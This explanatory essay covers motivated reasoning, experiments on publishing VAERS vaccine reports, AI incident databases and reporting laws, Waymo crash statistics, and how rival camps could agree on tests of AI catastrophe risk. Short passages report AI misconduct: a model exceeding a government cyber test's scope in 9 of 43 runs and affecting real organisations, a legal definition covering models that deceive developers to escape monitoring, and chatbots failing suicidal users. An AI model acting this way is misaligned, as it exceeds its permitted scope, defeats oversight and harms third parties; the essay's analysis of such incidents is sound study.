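People judge evidence more favorably when it supports what they already believe. In two experiments reported in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996), participants spent longer examining arguments that contradicted their beliefs, tried harder to refute them and judged them weaker. Similarly, students in the 1979 experiment who supported the death penalty rated the study on their side as better conducted than the opposing study by 3.1 points, while opponents of the death penalty favored the study on their side by 1.8 points.

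Rating unwelcome studies as worse is not enough to show motivated reasoning, because a careful reader would also trust a surprising result less. Suppose a reader is 90% sure that a vaccine is safe and thinks that any study of it has an even chance of being sound. A sound study gets the right answer nine times in ten, and an unsound one half the time. The reader should be 62% confident that a study was sound if it finds the vaccine safe, but only 26% confident if it finds the vaccine harmful. Even so, a finding of harm should raise the reader's estimate of the chance that the vaccine is harmful from 10% to about 21%. Guess and Coppock likewise found that people rated unwelcome studies as worse but generally still moved a little towards their conclusions.

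A better test is to randomly assign people to read different evidence. On the numbers above, the opponent of nuclear power who became more worried after a contained breakdown should go from 20% to 32% confident that the plant is safe after a year without any breakdown. If half of a group of opponents read about a breakdown, the other half read about a quiet year, and both halves became more worried, ordinary updating could not explain it, because a standard Bayesian cannot expect to move in the same direction whatever happens. Researchers cannot make this check if everybody reads the same account.

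Presenters can also ask people what they expect before showing them the findings. A supporter might say that a safe plant should run for ten years without a breakdown, then read about one and say that breakdowns are normal. The supporter can reasonably conclude that safe plants break down more often than they thought, but given their original expectation, they should also become less sure that this plant is safe.

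The 1979 experiment contains a hint of motivated reasoning. After supporters of the death penalty read only the result of the study that went against them, they reported moving 0.7 points against it. After they also read the study's details and its critics' objections, they reported having moved 0.7 points in favour. Opponents showed the reverse pattern with the study that went against them, reporting a move of 0.4 points in favour after the result and 0.9 points against after the details. The details may have given each side material to argue with. These are again people's own reports of their change of mind, and in the 2014 replication the supporters hardly changed between the two stages.

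Sometimes researchers cannot separate the two explanations. If they know only what people thought before and after reading one piece of evidence, they can usually invent expectations that make the change look rational. Guess and Coppock note that the Bayesian model is compatible with a wide range of results, even backlash. Jern and colleagues' account of the nuclear power study is therefore possible, but the study is only weak evidence for it.

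The tests can also miss motivated reasoning that happened earlier. A parent who believes that a vaccine injured their child may have decided years ago that doctors hide most injuries, because this explains why so few are on file. The parent can then respond consistently to each new count. Not everyone would agree that failing the quiet-year test shows a person is irrational. On Dorst's view, people who look harder for flaws in unwelcome evidence can drift in a predictable direction without being unreasonable at any step.

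### Thirty-one reports about the HPV vaccine

Scherer, Shaffer and colleagues (2016, *Vaccine*) tested what happens when members of the public read actual VAERS reports. They thought some people refuse vaccines because they doubt that anyone records the harms properly, and that seeing the reports might reassure them.

The researchers randomly divided 1,259 adults into three groups. All three read CDC's standard two-page leaflet on the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), which can cause cancer. The first group read only the leaflet. The second also read an explanation of VAERS and its totals for serious events in 2013, when about 10 million vaccinations were followed by reports of 24 people disabled and seven dead. The third read all of this and the 31 detailed reports. The table combines figures from Healio's *Access to detailed VAERS reports reduces vaccine acceptance* (2016) and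 a summary by The Communication Initiative, a network for people who work in health and development communication.

| What people read | Would vaccinate a 12-year-old | Perceived benefits | Perceived risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaflet | 73% | Rose | Fell |
| Leaflet and totals | 78% | Rose | Fell |
| Leaflet, totals and full reports | 61% | Fell | Rose |

The totals also slightly raised trust in CDC, and the full reports lowered it. The five-point gain in willingness from the totals is uncertain, because with about 420 people in each group, a difference of that size would arise by chance roughly one time in 11. Willingness was 17 points lower among people who also read the reports than among those who saw only the totals, a difference far too large to attribute to chance.

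Most people who read the reports did not conclude from them that the vaccine was dangerous. The most common answer, given by 167 people (40.5%), was that the vaccine had caused none of the seven deaths. Only nine people thought it had caused all seven. People who already considered the vaccine risky and people with less education were more likely to blame it.

Scherer and colleagues considered three explanations. People who feared the vaccine and people who trusted it did not react differently to the reports, which counts against the first explanation, that readers saw what they wanted to see. The second is that the reports may have made the injuries vivid enough to put people off the vaccine even if they thought it was not to blame. The third is that the medical jargon may have left readers less sure of their decision.

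Scherer favoured the idea that stories can influence people who do not completely believe them. That may be right, but the averages do not prove it. The whole drop in willingness could have come from the nearly 60% of people who, after reading the reports, thought the vaccine had caused at least one death or were unsure. It would help to know whether the 167 people who thought it had caused none of the deaths also became less willing to use it.

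The fall in perceived benefits is harder to explain as a response to evidence, since a report of a death has no bearing on whether the vaccine prevents cancer. But readers had learned about the benefits from CDC's leaflet, and they now trusted CDC less, so doubting the leaflet could have been consistent. They may also have had a fair reason to trust CDC less, because some of the files on the 96 children were thin, which would disappoint anyone who assumed that officials find out why each person died.

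The readers' views shifted in the same direction, whether or not they were reasoning well, so they did not polarize. This resembles the pattern Coppock describes, except that the shift was large. An agency that publishes detailed reports without explanation may therefore make its supporters more doubtful without bringing them closer to its critics.

Lower totals do not necessarily reassure people either. Reports to VAERS after HPV vaccination fell overall from 2015 to 2018, according to the US National Cancer Institute. Over the same years, the share of parents who gave safety as their main reason for not starting the vaccine rose from 13.0% to 23.4%, according to U.S. Pharmacist's *Unverified Safety Concerns by Parents Keep HPV Vaccine Uptake Too Low*. Most of those parents had probably never looked at the totals.

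### How to publish reports

Scherer and colleagues measured trust and willingness to vaccinate, which differ from understanding. A misleadingly low total of reported harms would probably raise willingness too. The aim of publishing reports should be to bring readers' estimates of the risk closer to what the evidence supports, even if some readers then decide against the product.

By that standard, "seven deaths in 10 million vaccinations" is better than "seven deaths" but still incomplete. Some serious harms are never reported, so the true number of deaths after vaccination could be higher. Some of the seven may also have been coincidences, as with the child deaths after COVID-19 vaccination. A complete entry would give the numbers of reports, doses and cases expected by coincidence, and a plausible range for the share of cases reported. Any of these that nobody has measured should be marked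 as unknown. This might be less reassuring than the version Scherer and colleagues tested, but critics would have less to correct.

People also tend to leave out context when they repeat the figures. In May 2021 the television host Tucker Carlson told viewers that 3,362 people had apparently died after getting a COVID-19 vaccine, and presented this as an apparent death rate. By then, CDC's review had found no evidence that vaccination had contributed to any of the deaths. By March 2023 reported deaths had reached 19,476, and CDC had attributed only nine of them to a vaccine, all after the Johnson & Johnson shot.

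In *Minimizing public susceptibility to misconceptions about the effects of vaccination*, a report for the Annenberg Public Policy Center, Jamieson, Jamieson and colleagues (2023) examined 92 randomly chosen web items that mentioned VAERS. Only 24 accurately described what VAERS contains, and half of those were fact-checks. In 77, the author stated or assumed that the vaccines were unsafe, though that count includes items that only listed reported events.

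They recommend putting the warning in the system's name. "Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System" places "vaccine" next to "adverse event" and makes every event sound serious. They would rename it "Vaccine Safety Watch: Incident Reporting System" and have officials describe its contents as raw and unconfirmed. Until the name changes, they want officials to always add the system's subtitle, "A National Program for Monitoring Vaccine Safety".

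Some evidence suggests that the misunderstanding matters. In their April 2022 survey, 55% of people who thought deaths reported to VAERS were confirmed as caused by the vaccines also believed that the vaccines had killed thousands of Americans, compared with 24% or fewer of those who knew the deaths were unconfirmed. But people who already feared the vaccines may have been readier to assume that the deaths were confirmed, in which case a new name would change little.

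Jamieson and colleagues cite Japan as evidence that names matter. In 2002, psychiatrists there replaced a term for schizophrenia that meant "mind-split disease". Within three years, the share of patients whose doctors told them the diagnosis rose from 36.7% to 69.7%. This shows that a name can change how doctors behave, but it is weak evidence that a new name would help the public interpret a database.

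"Incident" is a good replacement for "adverse event", because it implies nothing about the cause. "Safety Watch" is more doubtful. The report lists priming people to think of safety as one of its advantages, and critics of vaccination could fairly call that spin. "Unconfirmed deaths" is also a poor label, because it sounds as if the person might still be alive. "Deaths after vaccination, cause not established" is longer but accurate. US officials have not adopted the idea, and the FDA kept "adverse event" in the title of the dashboard it launched in March 2026. Any change to VAERS would now need the support of a department led by Kennedy, whose 2021 tweet about seven deaths among teenagers is the proposal's main example of how people misuse the reports.

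The hardest decision is what to do with the detailed narratives. Paul Offit, a vaccine scientist whom Jamieson and colleagues quote, called VAERS mostly "misleading noise" in 2016 and suggested that the country could manage with the Vaccine Safety Datalink alone. Dropping VAERS would remove a source of confusion, but it was through VAERS that CDC noticed the problem with RotaShield. A milder option is to keep collecting reports and publish only the totals. Scherer and colleagues' results seem to support this, since the group that saw only the totals was the most willing to vaccinate.

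But these studies measured how people react to reading reports. There does not seem to be an experiment on how people react to learning that officials have kept reports from them, and the cases in earlier sections suggest that withholding reports could do serious harm. When a Senate subcommittee described in 2026 how FDA officials had stopped Ana Szarfman's analyses, opponents of vaccination could point to the decision to hold the work back as evidence. The staff review of the 96 child deaths reached fairly moderate findings, but because Senator Johnson published it, many people would first have heard of it as something the FDA had hidden.

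Readers can also learn things from the narratives that they cannot learn from totals. The Wisconsin trooper connected a fatal crash to General Motors' ignition switch by reading other drivers' complaints on NHTSA's website. Researchers and journalists need access to the narratives to check whether an agency has classified its cases fairly.

A sensible compromise is to keep every report public, with personal details removed, but to show readers the totals and their context first. Each narrative would then appear beside what investigators found, the records they could not get, and how often the same illness occurs in unvaccinated people. Where reviewers disagreed, as they did over several of the 96 deaths, the page should give both opinions.

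Nobody knows whether readers would react to annotated reports as they did to the bare ones, but it would be easy to test. Researchers could repeat the HPV experiment with two more groups, one that reads the same 31 reports with the investigators' findings attached and one that is told the reports exist but is not allowed to see them. They should ask each person to estimate the risk and to say whether they would vaccinate a child, and they should recruit enough people who distrust the CDC to study them separately. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points, they would need about 1,150 people in each group, nearly three times as many as Scherer and colleagues had.

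## Applying the same checks to AI incident logs

Officials who monitor vaccines have rough counts of the doses given and medical records they can search for unreported harms. People who argue about the risks of AI usually have neither. They have incident logs, built mostly from news stories, and a few recent laws that require companies to report the worst events to governments. The earlier checks still apply to these logs, but often nobody has the figures they require. Driverless cars are the main exception, because American companies must report serious crashes and we know roughly how far the cars have driven.

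### Where the entries come from

Contributors and editors build the AI Incident Database by hand. It had 1,460 incidents by mid-2026, according to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026). Most contributors submit articles they come across, though some also run keyword searches. Editors then decide whether each article describes "an alleged harm or near harm event" that involves AI.

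The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, automates the same job. Its monitor draws on a news service that processes over 150,000 articles and picks out about 1,000 AI-related events a day. Language models then label each event an "incident" if AI led to harm, a "hazard" if it plausibly could have, or unrelated, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. The OECD does not verify the entries, which numbered about 19,660 on 5 December 2026.

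Although both logs rely on the news, their totals are very different. The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The OECD monitor recorded 435 in a single month at the start of 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*. Some of the gap comes from double counting. The OECD's software adds articles to an event for only four days, so a follow-up story a month later is likely to become a new entry. On 4 December 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* had two entries for the same fall in the price of Bitcoin, which came after investors sold it for fear that AI would break its encryption.

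Researchers at MIT run a third log, the AI Incident Tracker, which takes all its incidents from the AI Incident Database. They use a language model to read the reports and label each incident by type of harm and severity. Simon Mylius, one of the researchers, says in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) that trends are very hard to see when chatbots and self-driving cars share one list. The researchers had not fully validated the labels by January 2026. Mengesha and colleagues tested a similar tool of their own and found that it agreed with human raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other, but at most four people did the rating.

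### What companies must report, and who sees it

Several new laws require companies to report incidents, including some that journalists would never hear about. The table draws on *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) and on Mengesha and colleagues. The source for New York's deadline is The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Deadline | Who receives it |
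|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants | Deaths; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | National authorities |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incidents | Without undue delay | The EU AI Office |
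| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced ("frontier") models | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | The same incidents as in California | 72 hours | State officials |

California's definition covers four kinds of event. Three require actual harm: a catastrophe, a loss of control that kills or injures someone, or a death or injury that results from theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). In the fourth, a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A company must report this kind of near miss even if nobody is hurt. A suicide after months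 of conversation with a chatbot would not normally qualify.

The public will see little of the information in these reports. CalMatters (2025) reports that nobody can obtain the Californian reports through a public records request. Legislators and the governor can receive them, possibly with trade secrets removed, and from 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will write a yearly report on the incidents. In Europe, no authority is required to combine or publish the reports.

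Companies may report more fully if their reports stay secret, and officials can act on a report that nobody else has seen. But both sides of a public dispute would have to trust the officials' summary. That can be hard, as with the review of the 96 child deaths after COVID-19 vaccination, when people argued about the count for months before they could read the cases.

### Six places where a harm can drop out

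Mengesha and colleagues describe the route into a public log as a funnel with six filters. Suppose a scammer clones a man's voice and persuades his mother to send money. Her loss reaches a log only if it passes all six:

1. *Detection.* She has to realise that somebody cheated her.
2. *Attribution.* Somebody has to work out that AI produced the voice.
3. *Recording.* Her bank or the police have to write it down, and keep the record.
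4. *Disclosure.* Somebody who knows about it has to tell a journalist or another outsider.
5. *Capture.* A contributor has to submit the article, or the OECD's software has to find it.
6. *Scope.* The event has to fit the log's definition of an incident.

The losses multiply across the six filters. If half of all cases of one harm get through each filter, one in 64 reaches the log, or about 1.6%. If 90% of cases of another harm get through each filter, 53% reach it. Two equally common harms would then differ 34-fold in the log, even though nobody would have noticed a dramatic failure at any one filter or office.

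The harms most likely to be logged are sudden, dramatic and obviously caused by AI, with English-speaking victims who can make themselves heard. Mengesha and colleagues give the examples of a chatbot's shocking answer that spreads on social media and a fatal crash that a regulator investigates. Bias that ends up in court has a moderate chance of being logged. The harms most likely to be missed are slow and spread over many people. In one of their examples, a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country marks down everyone in certain postcodes until the lender replaces it. No applicant can see the pattern, so nobody complains.

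There is some evidence about two of the filters, detection and attribution. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. More than a third of the incidents logged since 2023 have no known AI developer. Daniel Atherton, the AI Incident Database's lead editor, told Booth that when a scam spreads on Facebook, reporters name Meta but not the tool the scammers used.

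The risk of lawsuits can affect whether companies disclose AI incidents, as it can for doctors. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, a critic warns that reporting to a proposed federal database could expose companies to litigation. A supporter from the Future Society, a non-profit, replies that a company could show in court that it took reasonable care if it took part in shared monitoring and fixed the problems it learned about. Both could be right, since a report may help a company that acted on it and hurt one that did not.

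The final filter depends on definitions, and *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) found no consensus on what an AI "incident" is as of July 2025. Legal definitions have the same weakness. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) sets out eight criteria for deciding which incidents to escalate and tests them on ten cases, including cyberattacks and psychological harm. It concludes that common features of such criteria cause incidents to be systematically missed.

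Most AI harms have no second, more complete list to compare with an incident log, so researchers cannot estimate what share of them the log includes, the way they can for vaccines. Once someone has removed the duplicates, a log gives a rough minimum, but no standard multiplier can turn it into a total.

### Logging the news during a news boom

The AI Incident Database's yearly total rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, according to Booth, and by October the 2025 total had already passed 2024's. Since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, far more people have used AI, far more journalists have written about it, and the systems have changed. Any of these could have raised the total.

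The OECD has tried to allow for the boom by dividing the number of incidents by the number of all AI-related events in the news. In January 2026, its *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026) reported that this share had stayed stable while the number of incidents rose, but according to the monitor's home page, the share has fallen. The share is a useful check on the claim that AI news is becoming more alarming, but like the proportional reporting ratio for drugs, it leaves out how much people use the product. Suppose there were 100 incidents among 10,000 AI events one year and 300 among 30,000 a few years later. The share is 1% both times, but incidents per use rose by half if use doubled in between, and fell by 70% if use grew tenfold. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026), published in February, compares 14 themes, such as child safety and cyberattacks,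 and finds that some are gaining share of the coverage and others are losing it. A theme can lose share even while the harm becomes more common, if reports of other harms grow faster.

We can also apply the four checks for stimulated reporting:

- *Timing.* The AI Incident Database took in fewer reports in 2022, but Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian (2024), in *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism*, put this down to how the data were collected. Anyone who measures growth from that year will exaggerate it. The OECD changed its method of classification in November 2024 and has been relabelling older entries since.
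- *Who filed.* Because so few people submit most of the AI Incident Database's entries, the total depends on how they spend their time. Early in 2026 an editor searched Balkan news sources for incidents that the database had missed, as AI Incident Database (2026) explains in a review of 109 new entries.
- *Age of the events.* Some of those 109 events happened well before the three months in which the database added them. A chart by date of entry would show them as a rise in 2026.
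- *Comparable products.* The MIT labels show that reports of AI-generated misinformation and of discrimination fell in 2025, while reports of people using AI maliciously have risen eightfold since 2022. A general rise in attention would have raised all three. But reporters may simply have moved on from discrimination to scams.

Atherton agrees that the rise in incidents partly reflects closer media scrutiny, and his own work has added to that scrutiny. Early in 2026 he wrote on the database's blog that fraud using deepfakes (fake images, video or audio of real people) had become "a default business model". Four days later the *Guardian* ran a story whose headline called the post a study (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*). The newspaper was reporting on a database that is itself compiled from newspaper reports.

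Another problem with the OECD monitor is that a warning about AI can become an entry. Its hazards for 4 and 5 December 2026 include a speech by the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, and Bill Gates's advice to the US Congress. Publicity about a vaccine prompts people to send reports to VAERS, but VAERS staff do not enter the publicity itself as a report. Someone who cites the OECD's combined total as evidence that experts are right to worry is partly counting the experts' worries. The monitor has a filter that removes hazards, and anyone comparing harms should use it.

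### Counts without exposure

Abraham and colleagues argue that a log cannot measure risk unless we also know how widely the systems are used and what share of the harms people report. For deepfakes, they had 296 incidents from the AI Incident Database, dated from March 2017 to September 2025, but nobody counts how many deepfakes people make. To estimate use, they turned to stars, which programmers give to projects they like on GitHub, a website for sharing code. They added up the stars of eight popular deepfake programs, halving the weight of each star every two years. They also allowed for public interest, measured by Google searches for "deepfake".

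The raw count of incidents surged in 2023. The adjusted figure jumped earlier, in March 2022, and stayed above its average for the remaining 43 months. Abraham and colleagues conclude that deepfake harm has become a lasting problem that nobody has brought under control.

That may well be true, but the stars are weak evidence for it. Someone who makes a deepfake with a commercial app doesn't add a star on GitHub. If people moved from the eight programs to apps, the estimate of use would be too low and each use would look too dangerous. Abraham and colleagues found the same jump when they aged the stars faster, so the jump doesn't seem to depend on that choice, but this doesn't show that stars track use at all. They link the jump to two face-swapping programs, Roop and FaceFusion, which appeared in 2023. They do say that their result describes reporting relative to the availability of tools,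 rather than the risk per deepfake.

Mengesha and colleagues tried the same for chatbots and suicide, with better data. OpenAI had said in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The researchers applied that share to the estimated number of Americans using any chatbot, which gave about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. Based on OpenAI's published tests of its models, they assumed that 60% of answers in such conversations were undesired until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% after that.

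Multiplying the two gives about 2.4 million conversations in 2024 in which a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or failed to discourage them, and 4 million in 2025. These harmful conversations increased about 1.7-fold while exposure tripled, so the rate per conversation fell from 60% to about 33%. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Someone who looked only at the log would have seen a sixfold rise and might have concluded that chatbots were becoming more dangerous to talk to.

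The estimate depends heavily on OpenAI. The fall from 60% to 33% comes from the company's own test results, averaged over the year, so a critic who distrusts the company has no independent reason to accept it. The tests also used especially hard conversations, so 60% is probably too high for ordinary ones, and the estimate of millions of bad answers is probably too high as well. Most of the individual cases in the log are suicides or self-harm, while the estimate counts bad answers, most of which presumably led to no injury. Mengesha and colleagues give only a 59% chance that harm per conversation is falling while use grows. They could not classify cyberattacks on banks or deepfake scams, because nobody knows how many attempts fail.

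### Driverless cars, where the miles are known

Driverless cars are the best test of whether exposure data can settle an argument about AI. Since 2021, NHTSA, the car-safety regulator, has required companies to report certain crashes in which an automated driving system was in use in the 30 seconds before impact. Companies must report such a crash if it killed someone or sent them to hospital, set off an airbag, left a vehicle needing a tow, involved a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, or caused a specified level of damage. California also requires companies that test driverless cars to report every collision within ten days and to report their mileage every year.

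These reports allow a direct check on the news logs. Between January 2019 and February 2025, the AI Incident Database never recorded more than four driverless-car incidents in a month, while California received up to 22 collision reports. Abraham and colleagues found that the two series hardly moved together, with a correlation of 0.12, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none. When they used the same rules to sort each month into phases such as "rapid expansion", the two sources agreed in 15% of months, compared with about 10% expected by chance. Some mismatch was inevitable because journalists have no reason to cover minor collisions. Still, the news log was a poor guide to the official record in the one field where anyone could check it.

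The official counts also have to be divided by the miles driven. Mengesha and colleagues found 537 driverless crashes in NHTSA's data for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025. They estimated that the cars drove about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so the rate fell from 9.4 to 5.4 crashes per million miles. The 2025 mileage is uncertain because it depends on what share of all driverless miles belongs to Waymo, a sister company of Google and the largest operator. They averaged two estimates of that share, 49% and 68%. Using either one alone puts the rate between about 4.4 and 7.5, which is still lower than in 2024. In June 2025, NHTSA also stopped requiring companies to report the most minor damage, which probably explains some of the fall.

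Compulsory reporting still relies on companies to disclose all the relevant facts. In October 2023 a car belonging to Cruise, then Waymo's main rival, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports to NHTSA and later paid a $1.5 million penalty.

### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers, because a falling rate does not show whether its cars are safer than people. Over more than 270 million driverless miles to June 2026, the company found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026). *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026) gives the difference as 841 crashes. Together, these figures imply about 185 injury crashes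 for Waymo's cars and about 1,026 for human drivers over the same distance, a gap too large for chance to explain.

An obvious objection is that Waymo did the calculation itself, and Loupia advises some caution about the method. But an independent study in July 2026 by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, reached a similar conclusion. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports its results as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles. Insurers pay for crashes whoever is driving, so they have little reason to favor Waymo.

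A more technical objection is that researchers may overestimate the human crash rate, which would make Waymo's cars look safer by comparison. Waymo must report its crashes, but many drivers who have a minor one never tell the police, so researchers have to estimate how many are missing. Uncertainty about the reporting rate matters less here. To cancel an 82% reduction, the estimated human crash rate would have to be more than five times the true rate, whereas a tenfold difference in the reporting rate was enough to explain the whole dispute over the 100 reports of harm after a vaccine.

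*Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half the miles Waymo drives in California carry no passenger. An empty driverless car has nobody inside to injure, while a car with a human driver has at least one person in it. Some of Waymo's advantage per mile may therefore come from driving empty, which makes nobody safer. As a severe test, we can throw out half of Waymo's miles and keep every one of its injury crashes. Human drivers would then have had about 513 injury crashes over the remaining miles, and Waymo's 185 would still be 64% fewer.

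The cars can also do worse in some places than their average suggests. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) identifies Austin as the exception in the insurers' study. The cars have driven fewer miles in any single city, so its figure is more affected by chance, but Austin residents have good reason to ask for the local rate.

The rarest and worst outcomes are the hardest to compare. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) reports the company's figure for serious crashes, which is even more favourable than its figure for injuries. But Americans die on the road at a rate of about 1.2 per 100 million miles, so we would expect only about three deaths in 270 million miles of average driving, and probably fewer on city streets. Even zero deaths over that distance would not show that the cars are much less likely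 to kill.

### Whether the rates changed anyone's position

Anyone who thought Waymo's cars injure people as often as human drivers do should now give up that view or explain how the comparison could be wrong by a factor of five. There does not seem to be a study of whether people have done either, such as one that measures the opinions of supporters and opponents of driverless cars before and after they see the rates.

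When Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled, *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) also reported that the fleet had grown, the crash rate per mile had fallen and most of the crashes were minor. Few news stories about vaccine injury reports include the number of doses. *Waymo makes case for robotaxi safety citing its data, including in Atlanta* (Turnbull, 2026) contrasted the company's figures with people's unease, after briefly mentioning fears that robots will take jobs or stage a coup. Crash rates don't address those fears, so some opponents could accept every figure and still want the cars off the road.

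Regulators' decisions are easier to observe. On 11 November 2026, less than two months after Waymo published its 82% figure, California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways. Several had driven into a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries, then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year, Fortune reported.

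The ban is consistent with taking the injury statistics seriously. The events were near misses, so they did not add to the count of injury crashes, and the count could not have given warning of them. Waymo had opened its freeway rides to the public only in November 2025, so most of the 270 million miles came from slower roads. A low injury rate there is little evidence about the risk of a car driving into a construction site at 65 miles an hour. The incidents also suggested a fault that every car in the fleet might share, unlike one human driver's mistake, which is no evidence about the next driver.

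Waymo's supporters could point out that nobody was hurt in these events, and its critics that the cars failed to recognise a closed road, just as readers disagreed about the nuclear breakdowns. It would help to know how often human drivers enter closed construction zones and how often they are hurt when they do, but Waymo's comparison covers only crashes.

California's ban was partial, and a week later the cars were still running on city streets. In September they had given about 357,000 rides a week in the state, according to Hubbard. Fortune's account does not show that the crash rates persuaded officials to allow this. But the decision fits the evidence, because the state restricted the cars on the roads where they had caused problems and let them keep running where they had a long record.

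## Choosing AI disputes that a log could settle, and agreeing the test in advance

Waymo's crash reports are relevant to the argument over driverless cars because the two sides disagree about something the cars already do every day. Many other arguments about AI concern events that have not happened. Each kind of dispute needs a different record, so it helps to work out what the two sides disagree about before collecting reports.

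| What the camps disagree about | Example | What the log would need |
|---|---|---|
| How often a harm happens now | How often an AI agent damages somebody else's computer system | Incidents, amount of use, and the share of incidents that anyone notices |
| Whether a safeguard holds | Whether agents stay inside a test environment | Every attempt, including those where nothing went wrong |
| Whether a catastrophe is likely | Whether AI will wipe out humanity this century | Agreement on which smaller events a high risk makes more probable |

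An agent is an AI system that acts by itself through tools such as a web browser. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 487 public reports about agents. In 336 of them a generative AI system took the action, and 81 of those (24%) involved real harm. That 24% is a share of reports, not the rate at which agents do harm, and it depends on what gets published. Security researchers' disclosures and demonstrations supplied 285 of the 487 records, and only five of those involved real harm, compared with 179 of the other 202. If researchers had published twice as many demonstrations, the 24% share would have fallen without any change in how agents behave. Like the news-based logs, the registry has no exposure figures.

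A test with a fixed number of runs works better. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, asked Claude Mythos 5, a model made by the American company Anthropic, to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test in 9 of 43 runs (21%), and its actions affected real people and organisations. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be from 11% to 35%, but the result rules out the view that such behaviour is practically impossible. However, AISI had deliberately left the internet connected, and the model ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public models, so the 21% is a poor guide to ordinary use.

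### A catastrophe that has not happened

Suppose a worried camp is 80% sure that the risk of an AI catastrophe is high, and a sceptical camp is 1% sure. Both agree that the log has a 30% chance of recording a serious incident within a year if the risk is high, and a 10% chance if it is low.

| Camp | Before | After a serious incident | After a year without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried | 80% | 92% | 76% |
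| Sceptical | 1% | 3% | 0.8% |

An incident is three times as likely if the risk is high as if it is low, so it triples each camp's odds that the risk is high. The worried camp goes from 4:1 (80%) to 12:1 (92%), and the sceptics go from 1:99 (1%) to 3:99 (3%). A quiet year multiplies both camps' odds by 70/90, or about 0.78. The camps always move in the same direction, but the gap between them grows from 79 percentage points to 89 after an incident, and only narrows to 75 after a quiet year.

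More years of records would help, but slowly. If the probabilities stayed the same and each year were independent of the others, the sceptics would need five years in a row with an incident before they thought a high risk more likely than not, and the worried camp would need six in a row without one before they thought it less likely than not. Real records would contain both kinds of year. If the risk really is high, about three years in ten would bring an incident, and the sceptics would take roughly 30 years on average to reach even odds, by which time the catastrophe might already have happened.

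If a log misses incidents, a year with none recorded is weaker evidence that the risk is low. Suppose only half of incidents reach the log, whether the risk is high or low. The probabilities of a recorded incident then fall to 15% and 5%. A recorded incident still triples the odds, but a year without one now lowers the worried camp's confidence only from 80% to 78%.

The camps could instead look for an event that would be very surprising if the risk were low. If they agreed that its chance of happening in a given year was 10% if the risk is high and 0.1% if it is low, one such event would raise the sceptics' probability that the risk is high from 1% to about 50%. But the event probably won't happen in any given year even if the risk is high, so they would learn very little in most years.

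Agreeing on the probabilities is the hardest part. A sceptic may think that badly designed software causes accidents at the same rate whatever the long-run danger. That sceptic would give the incident a 30% chance either way, so no number of incidents would change their mind about catastrophe.

### Twenty-two people look for a shared test

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, has tried to find such events with real people. In its 2022 tournament, specialists and skilled forecasters gave very different estimates of the largest risks to humanity. In April and May 2023, it followed up with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find evidence that would bear on their dispute.

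The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, published in 2024, describes 22 participants, half of them worried about AI risk and half sceptical. The worried participants were all specialists in relevant fields. The sceptics were two specialists and nine superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions. Both groups spent eight weeks reading, making forecasts and arguing online and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31.

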